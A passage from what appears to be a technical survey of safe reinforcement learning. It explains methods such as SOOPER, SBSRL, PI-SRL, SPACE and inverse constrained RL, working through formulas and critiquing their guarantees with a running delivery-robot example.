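- The model is calibrated, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics stay within its range of uncertainty for every state and action throughout training.

At the start, the prior policy could run the whole episode within the limit. The learner acts only after the check has confirmed that the robot could switch to the prior policy immediately afterward and still expect to finish within the limit. The robot should therefore always have a safe policy to fall back on.

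This reasoning can fail when outcomes are random. The rule adds up costs that have already occurred, so a risk that turned out well adds nothing. Suppose crossing a driveway has a 4% chance of a collision with a cost of 1. The model is exact, and the prior policy never collides. Before the first driveway, the total is 0 + 0.04, so the learner may cross. If nothing happens, the cost so far is still 0, and the learner may cross the second driveway. The expected cost of both crossings is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04 ≈ 0.078, which is over the limit of 0.05. With ten driveways, the chance of a collision is about 34%.

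This seems to contradict the theorem. The likely cause is a step in the proof that bounds the cost of a handover by averaging over all outcomes of the previous action, although the handover may happen only after the bad ones. The problem disappears if outcomes are nearly certain. Counting each risk against the robot's limit when it takes the risk, whether or not a collision follows, would also solve the problem. The robot would then have used 0.04 of its limit at the first driveway and would have to hand over at the second.

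The other theorem concerns reward. It bounds the regret over N episodes:

R(N) ≤ constant × Γ^(7/2) × √N

Γ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much one could learn about the dynamics from the data. If Γ stayed the same, four times as many episodes would double the total regret, so the average regret per episode would halve. But Γ grows with the number of episodes, N. The average shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which restricts the guarantee to fairly smooth dynamics.

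In the proof, regret comes from handovers that more knowledge would have made unnecessary and from planning with an inaccurate model. Both sources shrink as the uncertainty falls. The regret here includes the reward lost in every episode, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy and allows very low reward during the exploration stage.

The surcharge in the theorem is also much larger than a working system could use. Its weight is

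λ = C̄ × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β / σ_noise

where *n* is the number of values that describe a state and C̄ is roughly the largest cost of a single step. With γ = 0.99, n = 4, C̄ = 1, β = 2 and a noise level of 0.1, λ is about 5,900. A disagreement of only 0.00001 in a single prediction would then add 0.06 to the estimated cost and trigger a handover under a limit of 0.05. In the experiments, λ is a setting that Wendl and colleagues choose. On the cart-and-pole task, higher values made the agent more reliably safe and lower values earned more reward.

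### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues first tested whether SOOPER could improve a prior policy after the dynamics changed. They trained prior policies for five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, and then let the agents learn under different dynamics. In some tasks, a body part's length or a motor's strength changed. The race car's training model left out the interaction between the tires and the ground. All methods started from the same prior policies.

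SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, each exceeded it on at least one task. On every task, SOOPER's final reward was at least as high as that of any other method that stayed within the limit.

The reported costs are averages over 128 runs of the task, which fits a constraint on expected cost but can hide bad individual runs.

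In another experiment, the prior policy was learned entirely offline, from 2 million recorded transitions in PointGoal1. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and obtained more reward than the other methods. It also remained safe when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although no prior policy had been trained with them. This is some evidence that SOOPER tolerates violations of the theorem's noise assumption, as long as the prior policy is cautious enough.

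The strongest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which took an action 60 times per second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. Delays in steering and in the motion-capture system made it hard to control. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tire at twice the speed quadrupled the cost. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the constraint throughout training. The results were similar when the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded transitions, roughly ten minutes of driving.

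A good prior policy also speeds up learning. In one navigation task, the researchers halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. An agent that started from a policy trained on the larger goal learned the new task, while agents that started from scratch failed to learn it within 200 episodes. A simple braking controller also kept the robot safe as the fallback, but the agent learned more slowly with it than with the trained policy.

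### Testing a policy against many sampled models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the uncertainty surcharge with a set of complete models. Their method, SBSRL, draws M possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe in all of them:

J_C(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model f_m

As the agent collects data, the algorithm adjusts each sample to stay within the current range of uncertainty. The margin Δ allows for the difference between the real dynamics and the closest sample.

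SBSRL checks the whole policy before an episode begins, and no other policy takes over partway through. This avoids the problem with the driveways, because a policy that crosses two of them has an expected cost of 0.078 in an accurate model and so fails the check.

SBSRL also explores differently, by requiring each policy to pass through situations whose total uncertainty reaches a set minimum. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this requirement, the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can meet it any longer, there is little left to learn, and exploration stops.

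Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy run in training meets the cost limit. SBSRL then stops after finitely many episodes with a policy close to the best in a connected part of the safe set. This part contains only policies that can be reached from an initial safe policy through gradual changes that are all safe. If the delivery robot's initial policy passes a tree on the left, gradual changes cannot move its path to the right without sending it through the tree. SBSRL might therefore never find a better route on the right, although a lower safety margin can sometimes join separate regions.

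The proof depends on at least one sample being very close to the real dynamics. The number of samples this takes is

M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where *n* is again the number of values that describe a state, B bounds the complexity of the dynamics, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With δ = 0.05, n = 4, B = 1 and φ = 2, the formula asks for about 66,000 models. With eight values per state instead of four, it asks for about 1.5 billion.

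Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large but say that far fewer samples are enough in practice. They used 30 for the Gaussian process experiments and 5 for neural networks. Their main Gaussian process experiments also draw a new sample at every step rather than keeping each model fixed, which is faster but not covered by the theory. They describe the neural network version as a heuristic to which the theorems do not apply.

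| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed at the start | At least one safe policy | A safe prior policy that can take over | A policy that is safe by a margin under every plausible model |
| Safety check | Whole policy, under the worst plausible model | Each action, with a surcharge for uncertainty | Whole policy, under every sampled model |
| Exploration | Separate stage that ignores reward | Bonus for uncertainty | Minimum uncertainty per episode |
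| Guarantee for reward | Final policy close to the best reachable one | Average regret falls toward zero | Final policy close to the best connected one |
| Preparation for neural networks | 200,000 steps without a safety penalty | Training in a simulator or on offline data | Training on offline data |

On the pendulum task, SBSRL approached the best policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration. In five larger simulated tasks, it stayed within the limit in every episode while earning more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER. Those results come from 25 runs per task, from five different starting points. Overlapping groups at ETH Zurich developed the three methods, and each group ran its own comparisons.

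On the real race car, SBSRL also improved on its prior policy while staying within the cost limit, in three repetitions of 75 episodes each. A version that used only the ensemble's average prediction had higher costs during training. The limit deliberately allowed light contact with the tires.

### When the model is wrong

All three guarantees require calibrated uncertainty. With δ = 0.05, the model may be wrong in up to one training run in 20, and the theorems do not bound the cost in that run.

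Calibration is hardest to confirm in situations the agent has not visited, where it matters most. Suppose five networks, trained only on data from dry pavement, predict that the delivery robot needs 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 meters to brake from 2 meters per second. The standard deviation of these predictions is about 0.06 meters. On wet pavement, the robot needs 2.5 meters, about eight standard deviations above the average prediction. The networks agree because they were trained on the same data, so neither penalizing disagreement nor checking each network's prediction would reveal the danger. Recalibration can widen the uncertainty after comparing predictions with measurements, but it needs some measurements from wet pavement.

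Gaussian processes come with a formula for the width of the range, but it requires the bound B on the complexity of the dynamics. If the designer sets B too low, the range is too narrow from the start. If B is too high, few new policies pass the check and learning slows down.

The prior policy can also be unsafe. Suppose a simulator predicts that it causes 0.01 collisions per trip, but the real rate is 0.08 because real pedestrians behave less predictably than simulated ones. SOOPER then hands control to a policy that breaks the limit of 0.05. New data may eventually correct the estimate, but SOOPER has no safer policy to switch to. Wendl and colleagues tested three prior policies with different degrees of caution on PointGoal2, a navigation task with more obstacles, and SOOPER stayed safe and reached a similar final reward with each. The experiment shows that SOOPER can make up for an overly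 cautious prior policy, but all three policies were safe to begin with, so it didn't test whether SOOPER can make up for an unsafe one.

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantees cover only expected cost, so individual accidents can still happen. If the robot collides with something in the alley, the prior policy takes over only afterward. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave limits on individual states to future work.

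## Demonstrations as a starting policy and a limit on exploration

SOOPER and similar methods need a policy that is safe before learning starts. People or existing controllers can often provide one by demonstrating the task. Suppose human couriers steer the delivery robot by remote control for a few weeks while it records every trip. The robot can copy their steering to get a first policy. It can treat the places they drove through as safe, at least with a courier in control. It can also measure how much its behavior differs from theirs, and the operator can limit that difference.

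### Learning from a teacher without deliberate exploration

An early theoretical result suggested that demonstrations could make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Earlier algorithms with performance guarantees steered the agent into poorly understood states to learn about them, which could easily crash an autonomous helicopter. Abbeel and Ng (2005) showed in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a teacher's demonstrations can skip this step and still perform nearly as well as the teacher. The blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* summarizes their algorithm:

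1. A person controls the machine while it records data.
2. The algorithm fits a model of the dynamics to the data.
3. It finds the policy that earns the most reward in the model.
4. The agent runs this policy. If the policy works well, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it adds the new data and returns to step 2.

The demonstrations make the model accurate in the states the teacher visits, so it predicts the teacher's reward correctly. The predicted reward for the best policy in the model is at least as high. If that policy earns much less than predicted in reality, the model must be wrong about some of the states it visited, and the failed run provides data about those states. This can happen only a limited number of times. The algorithm scales polynomially with the number of states in problems with finitely many states, and with the number of values that describe a state in systems with linear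 dynamics.

This guarantee covers only reward, and the failed runs in step 4 happen in the real world. Suppose no courier has used a certain alley, and the model wrongly predicts that it is fast and empty. The robot drives in at full speed and hits a parked bicycle. The new data corrects the model for this alley, but the robot can make a similar mistake in the next one. Abbeel and Ng's method therefore prevents accidents caused by seeking out unfamiliar states, but not those caused by trusting an inaccurate model. SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty is meant to prevent the second kind.

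### Why a copy of a safe driver can be unsafe

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to choose the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Even if the couriers never left the sidewalk, an accurate copy is not guaranteed to stay on it.

Suppose the copy makes one steering decision per second. In states like those the couriers visited, it makes a wrong choice with probability ε = 0.001, which takes the robot onto the road. Each second on the road costs 1. If the robot returns to the sidewalk after one second, the expected cost of a trip of T seconds is about εT. But the recordings contain no example of getting back, because no courier ever drove on the road. In the worst case, the robot stays there until the trip ends. The expected cost is then at most

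ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T (T + 1) / 2

This bound grows with the square of the trip's length. The table gives the exact values for three lengths.

| Length of trip | Chance of at least one error | Expected cost if the robot returns at once | Expected cost if it never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 10% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 seconds | 18% | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 seconds | 33% | 0.4 | 70.5 |

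The copy would score 99.9% in every row if tested on recorded courier trips. Such a test can't reveal the problem because it includes only states that the couriers reached. The quadratic growth is a worst case, however. On a wide sidewalk, where the robot can correct a small error before it reaches the road, the growth may be only proportional to the length of the trip.

García and Fernández (2014) describe such a failure in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded a safe controller hovering a simulated helicopter for 100 episodes and stored all 600,000 state-action pairs. A policy that looked up the nearest stored state and repeated its action kept crashing the helicopter. Policies copied in the same way usually failed to balance a pole on a cart, but worked well for parking a car and running a simulated company. Helicopter episodes last up to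 6,000 steps and pole episodes up to 10,000, while company episodes last 52. This fits the calculation above, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

### Adding noise to a demonstrated policy

PI-SRL, the method García and Fernández propose, keeps the teacher available while the agent learns. The teacher is an automatic controller that performs the task safely but far from optimally. In PI-SRL, a state is known if it is within a distance θ of a stored state, and unknown otherwise.

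In the first stage, the agent copies the teacher. In a known state, it repeats the action stored for the nearest state, and in an unknown one it lets the teacher act and stores that action. The agent therefore collects examples in the states its own errors lead to, which recordings of the teacher alone would miss. With at most 49,735 stored examples, it hovered the helicopter without crashing, although it earned slightly less reward than the teacher. In the parking and pole tasks, the teacher rarely had to act after about 50 episodes, and the agent caused no failures in this stage.

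The second stage tries to improve on the teacher:

1. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action plus random noise with standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown state, the teacher acts until the agent is back in a known one.
3. After the episode, the algorithm discards the data unless the total reward was within about 5% of the best episode so far.
4. From the remaining data, it replaces stored actions with new ones that turned out better than expected. It also stores what the teacher did in unknown states.

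The noise setting σ controls the risk. In the parking task, a σ of 0.0009 caused no collisions but improved only slightly on the copy. A σ of 0.09 gave the highest reward but caused an average of 79 collisions in 500 trials, and 0.9 caused many more collisions and earned less. In the helicopter and company tasks, too, the settings that avoided every failure earned much less reward than riskier ones. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny σ and raising it until the policy is good or the damage becomes too high, so an operator may find the highest safe setting only after exceeding it.

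In the parking task, the teacher drove the long way around an obstacle. With σ at 0.09, PI-SRL first shortened this path and then found an even shorter one on the other side of the obstacle. SBSRL might never switch sides, but PI-SRL could because it allowed collisions.

PI-SRL uses closeness to stored states as a sign of safety, but a nearby state can still be dangerous. It sets θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher acts. If the couriers drive at 1 meter per second and the robot records its position every second, θ is 1 meter. A position 0.6 meters from the recorded path then counts as known even if it lies beyond the curb. A smaller θ would avoid this error, but the robot would need more examples and more help from the teacher.

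Demonstrations can also become outdated. When García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the car's steering after the copying stage, the car kept hitting the wall even with σ at zero. Learning also depends on the quality of the copied policy. PI-SRL still learned to hover almost optimally when it started from a helicopter policy that crashed occasionally, though with more crashes. When it started from one that crashed in nearly every episode, it improved, but its performance got stuck at a poor level.

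### Keeping a way back to demonstrated successes

PI-SRL uses the teacher only after the agent has entered an unknown state, when it may be too late to prevent an accident. SAVED, which Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2020, restricts exploration in advance by letting the agent explore only where it can probably return to states from which the task has already succeeded. This is a version of the returnability requirement in which demonstrations supply the states to return to.

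Suppose the delivery robot considers a detour through a parking lot, and the operator requires a 95% chance of getting back to the couriers' route. If 97 of 100 simulated detours end on the route, the robot may take the detour. The reliability of this check depends on the accuracy of the model used to simulate the detours.

SaGui replaces the demonstrator with a guide, a policy that learns to explore within the safety constraint before anyone specifies the task reward. A student then learns the task under its guidance. If safety requirements carry over between tasks, as Ray and colleagues conjecture, one guide can help many students. The guide still has to learn what is dangerous, so the method's accident count should include any accidents during the guide's training.

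### Collecting data only with a safe policy

The strictest option is to keep the learner from acting at all during data collection. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026), a separate behavior policy gathers all the experience. It must stay within a set of safe states and act randomly enough to try different actions there, but it does not have to perform well. A designer can build it from a controller or fit it to a dataset that contains no unsafe states. Because a fitted policy can still take unsafe actions, the dataset version learns offline from the recorded data and never runs the fitted policy.

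The algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the action with the highest estimate in the next state. This is risky here, because the estimate for an action that nobody has tried may be far too high. Lim and colleagues therefore weight each action by the probability b(a|s) that the behavior policy would take it:

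target = r + γ λ log( sum over a′ of b(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′, a′) / λ) )

Here s′ is the next state and λ is a fixed weight that controls how closely the learner follows the behavior policy. Before using b in this formula, the algorithm mixes in a small probability for every action, so that none has a probability of exactly zero. Once it has finished estimating Q, it derives the final policy:

π(a|s) is proportional to b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

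Suppose the delivery robot can take a wide sidewalk, a narrow sidewalk or the road. The behavior policy takes the wide sidewalk 90% of the time and the narrow one 10%, and never uses the road. Mixing in a small probability gives the road a weight of 0.001. The network correctly estimates the value of the wide sidewalk at 5 and the narrow one at 6, but it wrongly estimates the road at 8.

| Action | Weight b | Estimated value Q | Final policy with λ = 1 | Final policy with λ = 0.25 |
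|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide sidewalk | 0.898 | 5 | 75% | 1% |
| Narrow sidewalk | 0.101 | 6 | 23% | 3% |
| Road | 0.001 | 8 | 2% | 96% |

With λ = 1, the robot mostly follows the behavior policy but uses the narrow sidewalk more often. With λ = 0.25, the wrong estimate outweighs the behavior policy, and the robot nearly always takes the road. The method can therefore avoid every violation during training and still produce a policy that causes one in deployment.

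Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, and on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. On FrozenLake, the learned policy reached the goal more often than the behavior policy that supplied its data. Learning was also faster and steadier than with ordinary Q-learning. On CartPole, the method reached the best possible score with discrete actions, while most competing methods failed or were unstable. In the most restrictive settings, with an imperfect estimate of the behavior policy, it was too cautious and scored poorly.

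These tests provide little evidence about whether the approach can eliminate violations in practice. For CartPole, Lim and colleagues judged safety by how far the pole tilted. They assume rather than prove that the behavior policy stays in the safe set, and they acknowledge that this is easy to ensure in some environments and difficult in others.

### When the demonstrator had different constraints

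The methods described so far rely on a demonstrator who acted safely by the learner's standard. But a courier who knows the neighborhood may take routes that are too dangerous for a robot, and a driver may not know about a rule that the operator added later. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) presents SPACE, a method for such cases that learns from a baseline policy π_B, which may come from demonstrations and may violate the learner's cost limit.

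SPACE measures the distance between the learner and the baseline as

J_D(π) = E[ D(s₀) + γ D(s₁) + γ² D(s₂) + … ]

where D(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in state *s*. Each update has three steps:

1. **Reward step.** Starting from the current policy, the algorithm increases the expected reward within a trust region.
2. **Projection toward the demonstrator.** If the result is farther from π_B than a permitted distance *h*, the algorithm moves to the nearest policy with J_D(π) ≤ h.
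3. **Projection onto the constraint set.** If this policy exceeds the cost limit, the algorithm moves to the nearest policy with J_C(π) ≤ d.

The agent runs only the policy from the third step. PCPO, an earlier method without a demonstrator, uses the same projection step.

Suppose the couriers took the short route on 50% of their trips. This policy would have an expected cost of 0.105 for the robot, more than twice the limit of 0.05. The robot starts by always taking the long route. For simplicity, we measure distance in percentage points instead of divergence and set *h* to 20 points. The reward step raises the share of short trips from 0% to 5%. The second step moves it to 30%, the closest share within 20 points of the couriers' 50%. The third step lowers it to 21%, the highest share within the cost limit. With exact estimates, the robot reaches its best policy in one update, instead of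 the five it would need without the couriers at 5 points per update.

In this example, no policy is both within 20 points of the couriers and within the cost limit, so the second and third steps keep moving the policy in opposite directions until *h* reaches 29 points. A fixed distance causes a different problem if the couriers are too cautious. If they took the short route on only 5% of trips and *h* is 5 points, the robot cannot take it on more than 10%, so it earns 6.4 per trip instead of 6.84.

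SPACE therefore starts with a small distance and widens it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous update:

h ← h + v (J_C(π_k) − d)²

The constant *v* was 10 in the experiments. For a robot stuck at 10%, the expected cost is 0.029, so each widening adds 10 × 0.021² ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. With exact estimates, the rule would never apply here, because neither cost nor reward would change between updates. In practice, sampled estimates fluctuate, so the rule would apply fairly often.

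Yang and colleagues proved that a large enough widening makes the two sets of policies overlap and lets the learner reach the edge of the constraint set. The region may still exclude the best policy. For a simplified version of the problem, they also proved that SPACE comes close to a policy that small changes cannot improve in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², where ε measures how close. Neither result bounds the violations during training. Like PCPO, SPACE replaces the exact projections with sample-based approximations, so a policy it runs can exceed the limit.

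### What SPACE achieved

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five simulated tasks.

| Task | Rewarded behavior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Collect only a few red apples |
| Circle | Moving fast around a wide circle | Stay within a narrower zone |
| Grid | Keeping traffic moving through a street grid | No traffic light stays red for more than 7 seconds |
| Bottleneck | Moving many vehicles through a merge | Human-driven cars are slow for at most 10 seconds |
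| Car racing | Covering as much of the track as possible | Brake at most 5 times |

For car racing, a person played for 20 minutes with instructions to stay in the lane but without knowing about the limit on braking. A baseline policy trained on the recording earned a reward of only about 5. SPACE stayed close to this policy at first but moved away from it later, and eventually earned far more. When it reached a reward of 40, it had accumulated a third as many constraint violations as PCPO had at the same reward.

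Yang and colleagues report that, across all tasks, SPACE had ten times fewer violations and 40% more reward on average than other methods. It was also the only method in their main comparison to satisfy the constraints in every task. On the traffic grid, it ended with less reward than its competitors, but none of them found a policy that met the constraint.

The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. Two of the competitors discourage the learner from leaving the baseline with a penalty that is supposed to fade over time. The formula for the fading is unclear, since it would leave the stated starting weight of 1 unchanged. According to the paper's appendix, these two competitors matched or slightly outperformed SPACE on the gather and circle tasks, so SPACE's clearest advantage over them is on the more complex tasks. The constraints also cover things like braking and waiting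 times, so a tenfold reduction in violations does not mean ten times fewer accidents.

To test the widening rule, the researchers also ran SPACE with a fixed distance. On the circle task with a four-legged robot, the version that widened the distance earned 2.3 times as much reward as the fixed version. On the gather task, where a simpler robot collected apples, the two earned the same. A fixed distance does little harm if good policies lie close to the demonstrator's, but an operator seldom knows in advance whether they do.

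Another comparison used demonstrations only as a starting point. An agent first imitated the baseline until it earned the same reward, then optimized the reward without further guidance. On three of the gather and circle tasks, it met the cost limit but hardly improved its reward. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of randomness after imitation, which kept the agent from trying new actions. On car racing, the agent eventually matched SPACE's reward but learned more slowly and violated the constraint more often.

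### From offline training to learning in the world

Many recent methods use offline-to-online reinforcement learning, in which an agent first trains on a fixed dataset and then continues to learn by acting. The offline stage causes no new accidents, since the agent does not act. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy has to meet the safety requirements of an online system as soon as it starts collecting new data. The textbook recommends first testing the policy in simulation or with cautious estimates from the recorded data, then monitoring it strictly during further training.

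Moving from offline training to online fine-tuning can remove a safeguard. Offline methods usually penalize a policy for departing from the recorded actions, because its value estimates are unreliable for other actions. This penalty can also slow learning when the agent meets new conditions, so *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) drops it once the agent begins to act. The paper aims to make robots robust to disturbances, not to keep them within a cost limit. In a setting with real hazards, dropping the penalty would remove the limit on how far the agent departs from the recorded actions just when its mistakes could cause harm, so the agent would need another form of protection.

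*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) adds a recovery policy that takes over whenever the predicted cost of a robot arm's next action exceeds a threshold. The task policy trains offline first, then learns from the actions the arm actually takes. As with any safety critic, the protection fails if the predicted cost is too low.

Cai, Zhang and Wang, in *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, also separate learning from safety. A learner pursues reward freely, while a component called the guardian projects its actions onto those the rules allow. The guardian also applies the rules when the algorithm updates its value estimates. This could help with a problem in shields, where the algorithm credits an unsafe proposal with the reward earned by its safe replacement. The agent no longer has to stay close to the demonstrations to be safe, but its safety depends on whether the guardian's rules cover the real hazards.

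Recorded data can also define the region in which the agent may explore. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes this as the most successful approach to safe reinforcement learning, but notes that the available demonstrations often limit it. If no courier crosses a certain plaza in the recordings, the robot has to stay out of it. The recordings do not show whether the couriers avoided the plaza because it was dangerous or because they had nothing to deliver there.

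## Working out unknown constraints from safe and unsafe demonstrations

If couriers never cross a plaza even though doing so would save them time, the plaza is probably off limits. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) automates this reasoning. It takes a known reward and a set of safe demonstrations, looks for rewarding behavior that the demonstrators avoided, and treats that behavior as probably forbidden. A robot can then apply the inferred constraint where it has no demonstration to copy.

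### Inferring a rule from the routes nobody took

Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that demonstrators usually, but not always, choose well. In the notation of Yoo and Seo (2025), in *DIAL*, a demonstrator follows the trajectory τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(r(τ)/β) × 1[τ is permitted] / Z

Here r(τ) is the total reward, and β sets how random the choices are. The bracket equals 1 for a permitted trajectory and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm looks for the constraints that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

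Suppose the couriers could choose among four routes, and β is 1. In ten recorded trips, they took the street seven times and the park three times.

| Route | Reward | Probability with no constraint | Plaza forbidden | Plaza and alley forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaza | 8 | 66.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Street | 7 | 24.4% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Park | 6 | 9.0% | 26.5% | 26.9% |
| Alley | 3 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0% |

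Assuming the plaza is forbidden makes the ten recorded trips about 52,000 times more probable. Assuming the alley is forbidden too makes them only another 14% more probable, because the couriers would rarely have used it anyway.

Forbidding any route that is missing from the recordings raises the probability of the recorded ones at least slightly, so an algorithm that only maximized this probability would forbid everything the couriers had not done. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time, always choosing the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out a demonstration, and stop when the next one would add little. This greedy method also saves computation. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, note that searching all combinations of possible constraints is intractable.

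### Forbidden, unrewarding or merely unvisited

The conclusion about the plaza depends on knowing its reward. If cobblestones slow the couriers down and the true reward is 5, there is a 39% chance that ten unconstrained trips would all miss the plaza. An algorithm that still assumed a reward of 8 would infer from those trips a prohibition that does not exist.

It also depends on how consistently the couriers choose the best route. With β = 10, their choices are nearly random, and ten unconstrained trips would all miss the plaza with a probability of about 3%, compared with 1 in 52,000 for β = 1. The number of recordings matters too, since two trips would both miss the plaza 11% of the time even with β = 1.

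More recordings help rule out chance, but they cannot always show which rule the couriers were following. The couriers may have avoided the plaza because the city bans vehicles there, because they have to stay 5 meters away from café tables, or because cobblestones damage the cargo. If each rule excludes the plaza but none of the other routes, the recordings are equally probable under all three. However, the rules differ on whether couriers should avoid a paved square without a café in the next neighborhood.

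Papadopoulos and Vouros explain that ICRL usually settles such ties by looking for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the demonstrations. This keeps the robot from becoming needlessly cautious, but it will miss a real rule that is broader than the smallest one.

### Learning the rule with a neural network

A list of candidate constraints becomes unmanageable when states are continuous. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network ζ(s, a) instead. Its output lies between 0 and 1 and estimates whether an action is permitted in a given state. The estimate for a whole trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product over its steps, and 1 − ζ(s, a) serves as the cost. The algorithm repeats three steps:

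1. It trains a policy to maximize the known reward while keeping the inferred cost low.
2. It runs this policy and records the trajectories.
3. It adjusts the network in the direction

E_demonstrations[∇ log ζ(τ)] − E_policy[w(τ) ∇ log ζ(τ)]

The first term raises ζ for what the demonstrators did, and the second lowers it for what the policy did. The two terms cancel where the demonstrators and the policy behave alike. The weight w(τ) corrects for changes in the network since the policy was trained.

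The algorithm learns that the plaza is forbidden because an early policy drives across it and the couriers did not. A learner that infers a constraint from entirely safe demonstrations can therefore violate it many times in the process. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a robot trained the same way on a real street needs other protection until the network has learned the constraint.

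Multiplying over steps also makes long trajectories look dangerous. If the network rates each of 200 steps at 0.99, it rates the whole trajectory at 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that one unfamiliar step can make the whole trajectory count as unsafe, which leads to overly cautious behavior. They also describe the opposite failure, where the network gives a step an uncertain rating near 0.5 and the agent may take it because the reward is high.

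Their own method, SafeQIL, does not try to recover the constraints. It lowers the value of states that look unlike the demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations, and each step then counts in effect as

φ(s) r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) log φ(s)

With a task reward of 1, a step in a familiar state with φ = 0.9 counts as 0.89, and one in an unfamiliar state with φ = 0.1 counts as −1.97. An agent that has strayed can still gain by returning to familiar states. SafeQIL also penalizes the value estimate for an unfamiliar state if it exceeds the value of the closest demonstrated state. (The paper's formula picks the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so it presumably means cosine distance.)

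Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. For each task, a person used a keyboard to record 40 safe trajectories. The comparison included an unconstrained agent and VICRL, a version of ICRL that estimates a probability distribution over constraints. The table gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode, after training.

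| Task | Human demonstrator | SafeQIL | VICRL | Unconstrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 |
| Pressing buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 |
| Pushing a box | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93% compared with the unconstrained agent across the four tasks. But it fell far short of the demonstrators, who never violated a constraint and earned more reward on three of the tasks. On all four, its average cost also exceeded 25, the limit used in several earlier experiments on such tasks. The paper concludes that SafeQIL consistently lowers the cost compared with methods that infer constraints. This is true for the method of Malik and colleagues, but VICRL had a lower average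 cost than SafeQIL on three tasks. On two of those, button pressing and box pushing, VICRL also earned much less reward.

The results also varied widely between the three training runs. SafeQIL's cost for pressing buttons was 70, with a standard deviation of 73. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the goal-reaching agent's limit on the values of unfamiliar states, its average cost fell slightly, from 34 to 29, but the standard deviation rose from 3 to 14. The limit may therefore make the results more consistent, but this experiment found no evidence that it makes the agent safer on average.

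With two, four and eight times as many recordings, nearly all the methods tended to have a poorer balance of reward and cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's habits changed between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions, but they did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, an operator who keeps adding recordings from new couriers could end up with a less safe robot.

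### Why one penalty cannot serve several tasks

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that there may be no penalty that explains the demonstrations in ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the rewards are known. The obvious alternative of learning such a penalty and reusing it for new tasks may therefore be impossible.

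In the delivery robot example, a single constraint explains the best safe policy on two different errands, but a single penalty cannot. The short route earns 10 on the first errand and 20 on the second, while the long route earns 6 on both. The collision rates and the limit of 0.05 are the same for both errands, so the best safe policy takes the short route on 21% of trips in either case. For an agent with no constraint, this mixture can be optimal only if both routes score the same after the penalty. The short route's extra penalty must therefore be 4 for the first errand and 14 for the second.

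Lindner and colleagues also prove that a penalty can be unsafe even for the task it came from, for the same reason that no fixed penalty could make the robot settle on its 21% mixture.

### What two safe demonstrators prove

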